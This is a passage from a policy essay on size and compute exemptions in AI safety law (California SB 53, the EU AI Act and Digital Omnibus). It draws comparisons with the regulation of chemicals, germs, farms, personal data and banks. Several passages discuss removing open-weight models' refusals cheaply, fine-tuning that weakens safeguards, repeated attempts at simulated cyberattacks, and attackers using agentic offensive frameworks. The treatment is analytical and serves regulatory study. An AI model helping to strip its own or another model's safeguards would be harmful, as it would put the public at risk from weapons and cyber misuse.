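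How much it matters that a threshold catches some models needlessly depends on what the rules require of the models above it. If all 306 models had to take the screening test described earlier, at the illustrative price of $2,000 each, the total would be about $600,000, a very small sum for the industry. If each needed a full evaluation at $150,000, the total would be about $46 million. A regulator can therefore set a low compute threshold if the models above it only have to undergo a cheap check.

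### Ability that the count leaves out

A threshold also fails if developers can make a model more capable without much computation that the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify several ways to do this. Fine-tuning and distillation both let a company build on training that someone else has already done. Pistillo and Villalobos also list three others:

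- **Reuse.** A company starts a new model from parts of an old one, so the new model has less to learn.
- **Expansion.** It enlarges a trained network, for example by adding layers, and continues training from there.
- **Inference.** It lets the finished model use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best.

California's cumulative count deals with some of these, since it includes the earlier computation when a company fine-tunes or enlarges a model. But the total is little guide to how much the last step added to the model's abilities, which can be a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training loss was about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pre-training.

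Inference escapes the count completely, because it isn't training. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at a simulated attack gives an idea of the effect. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

Someone willing to pay for 20 attempts can therefore usually succeed with a model that usually fails on a single attempt. A real company, though, might notice the failed attempts and fix the vulnerability. Repeated attempts also work much better for hacking, where the attacker can see at once which one succeeded, than for biology, where finding out may take weeks in a laboratory.

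A legislature can't fix this by adding inference to the count, because a developer doesn't know when it publishes a model how much computation people will use to run it.

### Several trainers, one model

Training computation is harder to count when several companies train a model in turn. Suppose company A pre-trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and publishes it. Company B continues the pre-training with another 3×10^25 FLOP and publishes the result. Company C then adds 2.5×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and sells access. Training the finished model took 1.15×10^26 FLOP in total.

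The model is a frontier model in California because its total training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But none of the three developers used that much on its own, so on the better reading of SB 53 none of them is a frontier developer, and nobody is responsible for the model. On the other reading, C is the frontier developer because its training took the total past the threshold, although it did the least training of the three.

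Under the European one-third rule, B becomes a provider because it used half as much compute as A. Whether C does depends on which model counts as the "original". If it is the model C received from B, a third of the training compute is 3×10^25 FLOP and C falls short. If it is A's model, a third is 2×10^25 FLOP and C exceeds it. The first reading seems more natural, but it lets each company in a chain add more compute than the last without becoming a provider.

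Distillation is even harder to capture by counting training computation. If each of DeepSeek's million worked solutions ran to 1,000 tokens, fine-tuning Llama 70B on them took 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens, or 4.2×10^20 FLOP. If the model that generated the solutions used 50 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, generating them took about 10^20 FLOP more. Both figures are far below any legal threshold. Training the model that generated the solutions may have taken 10,000 times as much computation, and most of the skill in the solutions came from that training. SB 53 contains no instruction to count the computation used to train a different model that supplied the examples.

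Counting all the computation that contributed to a model also has drawbacks. Much text on the internet now comes from AI models, so a student who trained a toy model on it could have to count a share of the computation behind every one of those models.

### Revenue, headcount and the open-weight lag

Companies that publish strong open-weight models can be small by the measures that laws use. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, reported about $30 million in revenue for 2024 in the prospectus for its Hong Kong stock listing, and 385 employees in September 2025. Z.ai, a competitor in Beijing, reported about 312 million yuan (some $43 million) and 883 employees. Both companies have grown since, but California's $500 million threshold was about 16 times MiniMax's 2024 revenue and almost 12 times Z.ai's. Both would also have fallen short of the $50 million required for the FRONTIER Act's second tier.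 MiniMax is below the 750 employees at which the EU stops treating a company as a small mid-cap and Z.ai is above it, but this difference gives no reason to think that either company's models are safer than the other's.

Research and development spending is a slightly better guide than revenue, but the $1 billion trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would still exempt both MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent about $189 million in 2024 and Z.ai roughly $300 million, several times their revenue.

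The twelve-person company can do without the revenue and the research budget if it waits for someone to publish a model as good as the current frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

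So if a closed model gains a dangerous capability today, a small company can expect to have a similarly capable model within three to seven months. California reviews its definitions only once a year, and the FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. Open-weight models could catch up with the frontier several times between reviews under that bill.

Ergo also shows how little a company's revenue has to do with the model it holds. Amazon and the twelve-person company can hold exactly the same weights, though Amazon's revenue is over a thousand times California's threshold and the smaller company's is less than a hundredth of it.

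Supporters of a revenue threshold might answer that a lag of a few months still gives the large laboratories and the government time to find out what a new ability can do before small companies have it. This is a good argument for testing the leading closed models early, but not for exempting small companies once the lag is over.

### What a capability test depends on

A test of the model itself would treat Amazon and the twelve-person company alike. But the result can depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in. On OpenAI's written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss went from scoring zero to outscoring human experts after testers removed its refusals and trained it further. A regulator relying on the score of zero would have put the model far below any threshold.

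A rule therefore has to specify how hard testers must try, for instance by requiring them to remove the model's refusals and spend a certain amount on improving the model. Otherwise a developer that wants to pass can make little effort. An honest small company may also underestimate its model, because it doesn't have anyone who knows how to bring out what the model can do. This is one more reason for a skilled tester to examine the original model once, on behalf of everyone who later alters it.

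Chance also affects the results, since testers often make only a few attempts at long tasks. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If a law set its threshold at a 5% chance of completing the attack, those ten attempts couldn't show whether the model was above or below that threshold. A tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

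A model's results also depend on the test. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests and about as well on SecureBio's. Open-weight models are three months behind on general benchmarks and six months behind in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues found that a multiple-choice test may partly reward good guessing. A model with textbook knowledge of virology may score highly without being able to help anyone through the practical work, so a knowledge test alone would classify some harmless study aids as dangerous.

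A capability threshold, like a compute threshold, can go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that models max out most benchmarks within years or even months. A test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous ones from the rest. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

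Better access doesn't always settle the matter. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access than outsiders normally get. It still reported that much of the evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research allowed several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

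Capability test results are easier to verify for open-weight models. Without the developer's permission, any evaluator can download a model, remove its refusals, repeat tests run by the developer or anyone else, and publish everything. If two teams disagree, a third can test the same weights.

### What a serious evaluation costs

Evaluators seldom publish their prices, so we can only estimate costs roughly from the work involved. At the low end, stripping the refusals from Kimi K2.5 cost about $1,500, including the expert's time at $100 an hour. Running the 300 attempts mentioned above, at an hour each on a $768-a-day server, would cost $9,600.

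Staff cost more than computing in an evaluation. Three specialists working for six weeks at $100 an hour would cost $72,000, and biologists or hackers skilled enough to judge the results may well charge more. A basic evaluation of one kind of danger might therefore cost about $80,000, and one covering both biology and cybersecurity might cost about twice that. These are guesses, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the $150,000 used in earlier examples.

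The most expensive kind of test is a search for the worst that a determined attacker could do, for which OpenAI assumed a seven-figure computing budget. The twelve-person company could afford a test that finds obvious dangers, but not one that gives much assurance that there are no others.

When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on all three criteria. Computation does well on the first but less well on the others, given the December disclosures and the questions about shared training. A capability test seems to fail the first, because developers can't test a model before training it.

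That objection is much weaker for a downstream modifier, because the original model already exists. If a public body has tested it with its refusals removed, the twelve-person company can look up the result and learn, before downloading anything, which base models would require it to run a filter. It would still be uncertain about the effects of its own changes, but it can check those with the cheap screen.

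The table sets out the errors of each measure, assuming that a law used it alone.

| Measure | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue above $500 million | Strong models from developers the size of MiniMax or Z.ai; every copy that a small company alters | Weak models made by any large company |
| Headcount above 750 | Strong models from small, well-funded teams | Weak models made by large employers |
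| Training computation above 10^26 FLOP | Most of the Claude models released in 2026; skill gained by distillation or by spending more on each answer | Little at present, more as computing gets cheaper |
| Training computation above 10^25 FLOP | Efficient models such as Kimi K2 | Older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, and a growing number of ordinary new ones |
| Modifier's own computation above a third of the original | Almost every removal of safeguards | Large, harmless retraining, for example to add languages |
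| Capability test of the model as released | Models whose refusals hide what they know | Models that know the textbook facts but give no practical help |
| Capability test with the refusals removed | Abilities that testers fail to bring out, or that better techniques add later | Models that score well on knowledge tests but give no practical help |

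## Has harm come from the actors that size exemptions spare?

A test can show that a small company holds a dangerous model, but not that anyone has come to harm because of it. Both sides of the dispute cite misuse of open-weight models, often without asking whether a safety duty would have changed what the people responsible did. That depends on who they were:

- Criminals use a model to break the law, and would ignore a rule about testing it.
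- Careless firms obey the law but weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as the twelve-person company might when it trains a model on insurance letters.
- Sellers of unrestricted models run a legal business whose selling point is that the model refuses little or nothing.

An exemption changes what careless firms and sellers of unrestricted models do, because they would otherwise comply with the rules, but it makes no difference to a gang that hacks hospitals for ransom.

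Much of the dispute depends on how the harm divides among these groups. Suppose criminals working directly from public weights cause 90% of the harm from open-weight models, and the other 10% passes through law-abiding small firms. A duty that prevented half of that second share would cut total harm by 5%. If the shares were reversed, it would cut the total by 45%. Two people could therefore agree on the total harm and the price of a test but disagree about the exemption because they assume different shares.

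A criminal without a server may rent access from a seller of unrestricted models, so a duty on the seller would also affect the criminal. Evidence of misuse therefore counts against an exemption only if a law-abiding small firm had some part in the harm.

### Cyberattacks

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation for the falling cost of attacks. The frameworks are widely available, and attackers pair them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (These resellers sell access to models without permission.)

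The most prominent framework was Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Such frameworks were originally tools for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weak evidence about small firms that modify them. In Martin's account, the agency named six frameworks and no models. It didn't give the share of attackers who used open models instead of resold access, or report that anyone had altered a model. Attackers may not have needed to alter one. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations in government tests, so someone who downloads a model like that doesn't need a version modified by the twelve-person company.

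Regulating the makers of the frameworks is more promising, because some of them had a lawful purpose and would probably obey a rule. But a law that applies to models above some level of computation or ability wouldn't cover a program that contains no model, whatever the size of its maker. The attacks are a better argument for regulating attack software than for ending size exemptions.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't otherwise get, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports can be true, since attacks can rise markedly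 but still more slowly than the number of flaws found.

Investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used, because they usually see only the commands that reached the victim's computers. The model may have run on a machine they never find. The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model on an attacker's server. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks, but those analyses reveal most about the companies' own products. The shortage of incidents traced to altered open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that incidents involving them are rare.

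### Apps that undress people

The evidence that small businesses have done harm is much clearer for "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. An open-weight image model suits this business well because the operator can train it on pornography, leave out any filter and run it on rented chips.

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited undressing sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Some defendants were registered companies, but he could not yet identify others. In 2025 the online publication Indicator examined 85 such sites and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year, or about $420,000 each. The estimate is rough, because the operators don't publish accounts and one person may run several sites. If it is close, all 85 sites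 combined earn less than a tenth of California's $500 million threshold.

Large companies have caused the same harm. In January 2026 regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real women. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the harm comes from large suppliers and how much from small ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the harm from fake intimate images as well documented, but say systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited.

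These apps disprove the general claim that small AI companies pose only small risks, but they don't show that a size exemption in a law like SB 53 let the harm happen. SB 53 covers catastrophes and models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an undressing app needs a far smaller model. The law wouldn't cover the apps even if California abolished the revenue threshold.

### The European ban

Lawmakers have banned undressing apps, whoever makes them. In Britain, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering these tools. The EU's ban, part of the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

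A company may not put an AI system on the EU market if either of these is true:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Suppose the twelve-person company sells image software instead of a chatbot. An undressing app would break the rule because of its purpose. A general photo editor that undresses people on request, with no filter, would break it because the result is foreseeable. An editor with a good filter would probably be legal even if a stranger later retrained the model to get round the filter, because the retraining could count as a significant technical modification. A stranger who then sold the retrained model as an undressing app would break the rule.

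Removing a language model's refusals can cost less than $200, and a court might not call such a cheap change "significant". In that case, the developer of an open-weight image system would need safeguards that survive cheap fine-tuning, which may not exist. The recitals soften this a little. When someone gets round a system's safeguards, the provider's corrective action has to be reasonable for that system, taking into account how it was released, including as open source.

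Neither condition mentions revenue, headcount or computation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover any system that falls under the Act's prohibitions, and that a company can be a provider even if it charges nothing.

Under this ban, a firm's size affects only the fine. The maximum is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so the twelve-person company would face at most $210,000. Small mid-caps, the slightly larger firms that get concessions elsewhere in the Omnibus, do not get this lower maximum, so one with €100 million in turnover could face the full €35 million.

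The ban leaves gaps for the smallest actors. It prohibits use only by a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would fall under criminal law instead. Supplying a system counts as making it available on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an undressing tool for free may also escape the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an association of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, describes a provisional EU agreement on criminal law that would address systems "specifically designed or adapted" to make such material. The word "adapted" would cover people who modify existing systems, but the agreement still needs formal adoption.

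It is too early to know whether the ban works, and operators who hide their names or are based outside Europe will be hard to fine. But the ban shows that legislators can quickly write a rule for small suppliers. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council introduced it in March 2026, and it applied nine months later.

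A similar rule for biological weapons would be harder to apply. The maker of a photo editor can see at once whether its filter fails by trying a few pictures, but it takes an expert to judge whether a chatbot's advice about a virus is useful. Legislators also acted on undressing apps after there were already many victims, and a rule meant to prevent a pandemic would need to be in place before the harm occurs.

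### Chatbots with weakened or missing refusals

There is much less evidence about small firms that sell language models. The case against careless firms rests almost entirely on laboratory results showing that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens safeguards. There seems to be no well-known case in which investigators traced serious harm to a small company accidentally weakening a model's safeguards.

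Even if such harm occurred, it might go unreported. A company that doesn't know its safeguards have weakened has no reason to look for the consequences, and a firm exempt from the safety laws has no duty under them to report any. A victim's lawyer might blame the original developer, or never find out that anyone had altered the model. Accidental weakening may also do little damage in practice, because most customers use a company's chatbot for its intended purpose, such as asking about insurance.

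Some companies sell chatbots advertised as "uncensored" and built on open-weight models. Their customers include novelists and security researchers whom ordinary models refuse to help. A screening duty would affect these companies more than any others, since their products would fail the screen by design. The undressing apps show that similar businesses can do a lot of harm, but they are weak evidence about text, because a fake nude is harmful in itself, while instructions for a weapon do harm only if somebody manages to follow them.

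### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Researchers have no biological catastrophe to study, so they have tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease.

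Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also larger in the AI group.

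Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were far lower. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time.

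Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and get help from other people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, was one of the trial's two funders, though the funders had no authority over the design.

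None of the models were open-weight. But the developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were switched off, so the models were more like a downloaded model running without a filter than an ordinary product. They may still have refused some requests because of their training.

The models released since the trial matter more than any of these limits. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, and participants had Opus 4.1 for less than a week. If the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about three months, the twelve-person company can now download a model about a year more advanced than any in the trial.

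Judging by where people got stuck, newer models could help more. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill, and beginners did better at it than the researchers had expected, even without AI. Most people failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the DNA task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model should make fewer such mistakes. It might help less with the parts people learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out how much has changed, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

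The lack of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. If capable open-weight models had a 10% chance each year of contributing to one, the chance of three years without any would still be 0.9^3, or 73%. At 95% confidence, three years without a catastrophe rule out only an average rate above about one a year, which hardly anybody expects. The models available in those years were also weaker than today's.

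Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Cheap duties that are easy to repeal suit this situation better than expensive ones. If the danger turns out to be small, a cheap screen wastes much less money than a full evaluation.

### What a small company adds

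Hong and colleagues compared people using AI with people who could still search the internet, since an attacker would have the internet anyway. The same reasoning applies to the companies that supply models:

added risk = risk with the company's model available − risk without it

The twelve-person company often adds almost no risk, since an attacker with a server can use the public weights directly. An attacker without a server gains more if the company's chatbot stops refusing dangerous requests, but could perhaps rent a similar model elsewhere. Supporters of exemptions can fairly say that a duty on such a company would prevent very little harm.

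However, the same calculation of added risk can mislead when many companies are exempt, because an exemption can add risk even if no single company does. Suppose 40 would-be attackers can't run a large model themselves, and 50 small companies sell access without checking their safeguards. If one company adds a filter, all 40 attackers go to the other 49, so each company on its own adds no risk. If a duty makes all 50 add filters, the attackers have to look abroad or learn to run the model themselves. Perhaps half would manage it, and the duty would stop the other 20.

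The argument is also much weaker for a company that adds an ability. If the twelve-person company trains a model on unpublished virology data and the model becomes better at this work than any other available, attackers can't get equally capable help elsewhere. The same is true when an upstream developer publishes the first open-weight model with some dangerous skill. That developer adds far more risk than the hundredth firm to fine-tune the model, which is a good reason to examine new releases more closely than most modifications.

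But what is already available changes with each release. If each model is compared only with the one before it, every developer can say that its own model adds little risk. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1^10). A regulator could avoid this by measuring added risk against a fixed starting point, such as the models that were public when the law took effect.

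## How other fields of risk regulation treat small operators

Companies that sell altered AI models are new, but regulators of chemicals, germs, food, personal data, banks and websites have already had to decide how much to ask of businesses with little money that could do a lot of harm. Rules meant to prevent rare disasters mostly depend on what a business holds, not on its size. In other fields, small businesses often face lighter rules, though many lose this relief if their activities turn out to be risky. American banking rules depend much more on size, and officials still disagree about whether that contributed to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

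### Chemicals and germs

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 covers roughly 12,000 industrial sites and sets two threshold quantities for most of the dangerous substances it lists. The operator of a site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan. The directive does not exempt small companies. A family firm with 30 tonnes of chlorine has the same duties as a multinational with that amount, because a leak would be just as dangerous to people nearby.

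An operator can't escape by keeping a little of several substances. For substances with the same kind of hazard, the directive adds up fractions of the thresholds, and the site is covered if:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

q is the amount of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10 tonnes) and 30 tonnes of ammonia (threshold 50 tonnes) scores 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2, so it is covered even though it is below both thresholds.

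The directive also counts substances that could foreseeably form if a process got out of control. The plant near Seveso didn't keep a stock of dioxin, but a runaway reaction produced the dioxin in the cloud. Testing an AI model with its refusals removed is similar because it measures the danger that remains once the safeguards fail.

Small firms can cause disasters in this field. In May 2000, a depot belonging to S.E. Fireworks, a small company in the Dutch city of Enschede, exploded and killed 23 people. The EU's rules had no exemption for small firms, and it responded in 2003 by clarifying how the thresholds in those rules apply to fireworks and other explosives.

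American rules on select agents, the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, are stricter still. Any organisation that holds the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus must register, write security and safety plans, and accept inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. A start-up with one laboratory needs the same registration as a state university. Small quantities of toxins are exempt, so a researcher can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. Viruses and bacteria have no such exemption, because anyone with the right skills can grow more from a single vial.

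The select-agent rules also cover modification. Officials can exclude a weakened strain of a germ, but the rules apply to the result if somebody restores or increases its virulence, however little work that takes. This approach would suit fine-tuning better than the EU's one-third rule, which is based on the amount of work.

Registration hasn't prevented every lapse. In 2015 the US Defense Department disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax spores that it believed it had killed. Its method of killing them was unreliable, and its tests missed the survivors. This was a large, experienced laboratory, so the case isn't evidence that small operators are the main problem. It is a good reason for independent checks that a danger has been removed, whether from a vial or from a filtered AI model.

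### Why weights are harder to control than chlorine

An AI rule modelled on Seveso would have to set its threshold by what a model can do, rather than by how much of it a firm holds. A single copy of the weights gives its holder all the model's capabilities, so there is no equivalent of holding less than ten tonnes of chlorine. Inspectors can check a plant's chlorine by comparing deliveries with what is left in the tanks, but this wouldn't work for weights, which aren't used up and can be copied at almost no cost by anyone who has them.

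When an operator leaves the Seveso rules by removing its chlorine, its neighbours are safer. The twelve-person company can't reduce risk in the same way by deleting its copy of a public model, because everyone else still has theirs.

Germs are a closer match for model weights because they multiply. But a laboratory needs approval before it sends a select agent to another laboratory, the recipient must also be registered, and there are only a few hundred registered organisations. Similar controls could work for weights a developer has kept private. Once the weights are public, a register would list only the people willing to sign up. The comparison therefore supports duties on companies that sell access to a dangerous model, or publish altered copies of one, more strongly than duties on everyone who has a copy.

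### Small farms

The US Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 led to detailed rules on water, manure and hygiene for farms that grow fruit and vegetables. A farm gets a "qualified exemption" from most of them if it meets two conditions:

- Its food sales averaged less than $500,000 a year over the previous three years, adjusted for inflation.
- Most of those sales, by value, were to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles.

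The exemption saves small farms from fixed compliance costs. The condition about buyers limits the harm from contamination, because a batch sold locally reaches fewer people and is easier to trace. Exempt farms must show their name and address on the label or where they sell the food, and still may not sell contaminated food.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may withdraw a farm's exemption while investigating an outbreak directly linked to the farm. It may also do so before anyone falls ill, if conditions on the farm make this necessary to prevent an outbreak. The FDA must first give the farm a chance to respond, and a farm that loses its exemption normally has 120 days to comply with the full rules.

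It is hard to judge how well this works. The FDA can act only on problems it hears about, and it may never hear about an outbreak among a few dozen customers of one farm.

The twelve-person company would meet the spirit of the first condition but not the second, because it sells access over the internet to customers who could be anywhere. Waiting for an outbreak is tolerable with lettuce, since a small farm's first bad batch can harm only a limited number of people, but not with a model that could help someone start a pandemic. An AI version of this exemption would have to rely on the FDA's other ground for acting, which is dangerous conditions that an inspector can find in advance. Even then, 120 days would be far too long to leave a dangerous model on sale.

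### Records of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep a record of how they use personal data. Article 30(5) originally exempted organisations with fewer than 250 employees (EDPS, 2025), unless their use of data was likely to put people's rights at risk, was more than occasional, or involved sensitive information such as health records.

These exceptions left very little of the exemption. A company that pays its staff every month uses personal data more than occasionally, so almost any employer had to keep at least some records. In its statement *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, concedes that the exemption "did not always achieve its goal".

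In May 2025, the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring records only where the use of data was likely to create a high risk. The regulators broadly welcomed this but asked why 750 was better than the 500 first considered. Parliament and the member states then raised the limit again. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, the relief covers companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported on November 26 that members of the European Parliament had adopted the change.

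The limit went from 250 to 500, then 750, then 1,000, and there is no obvious reason why the risk to people's privacy would change at any of these numbers. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the right to data protection doesn't depend on the size of the organisation that holds the data. But the amendment removes only the duty to keep a record, and that duty still applies if the risk is high. A small company must still protect the data and respect people's rights.

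Roccia, who works for an association of privacy professionals, expects the change to make little practical difference, because companies will still have to work out whether their use of data is high-risk, and many will keep records anyway because they are useful. An AI exemption that excluded high-risk cases would have the same drawback. The twelve-person company would have to find out what its altered model can do before it knew whether it was exempt, so the exemption would save it money only if it could find out cheaply.

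### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress directed the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. The Federal Reserve then sorted large banks into four categories, with lighter rules for the smaller and simpler ones.

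Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, the bank was not subject to heightened standards as it grew. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

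The Federal Reserve also worked out which of the old rules the bank would have broken. One was the liquidity coverage ratio:

ratio = assets the bank can quickly turn into cash / cash expected to leave over 30 days of stress

The old rules would have required a ratio of at least 100%. In February 2023 the bank's was about 83%, a shortfall of some $14 billion. The bank would have passed a reduced version of the rule for smaller banks, but even that didn't yet apply to it. The old rules would also have made the bank count $1.9 billion in unrealised losses against its capital, and the Federal Reserve would have first stress-tested it in 2020 instead of 2024.

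The bank would not have survived the run even if it had met the liquidity rule. It would have held 83% of the required liquid assets, a shortfall of $14 billion, which implies that the rule assumed withdrawals of about $80 billion over a month. Depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw some $140 billion in two days. But earlier tests and visible losses might have led the bank to take fewer risks. The review concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. It also blames the bank's managers, and supervisors who were slow to act.

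Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) interprets a separate 2023 report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general as giving the threshold less of the blame. On this reading, the report blamed the lighter rules for weak supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling, and announced its first findings in September 2026 (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to make a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law had not caused the delays. According to a second set of findings (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul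 after SVB failure*), staff did take substantial action, but it didn't fix the problems because responsibility was split between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks.

The new review has its own weaknesses. A June letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) points out that Bowman voted for the 2019 changes, and that Starling appears to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed them. The Federal Reserve hasn't released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they drew mainly on existing evidence. In defence of the new review, the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the Fed's 2023 review as rushed and limited in scope.

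The two sides partly address different questions. Bowman's conclusion is about why supervisors were slow to deal with problems they could see. Even if she is right, the bank had too few liquid assets to meet the old standard, and the 2018 and 2019 changes meant it didn't have to. Those changes probably weakened it, but it is much less certain that the bank would have survived under the old rules.

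Size is a better guide to danger in banking than in AI, because the collapse of a bigger bank hurts more depositors and lenders. Banks also take time to grow. Silicon Valley Bank took two years to triple in size, and even that was too fast for rules that gave it long transition periods. A small company can acquire a much more capable model as quickly as it can download one.

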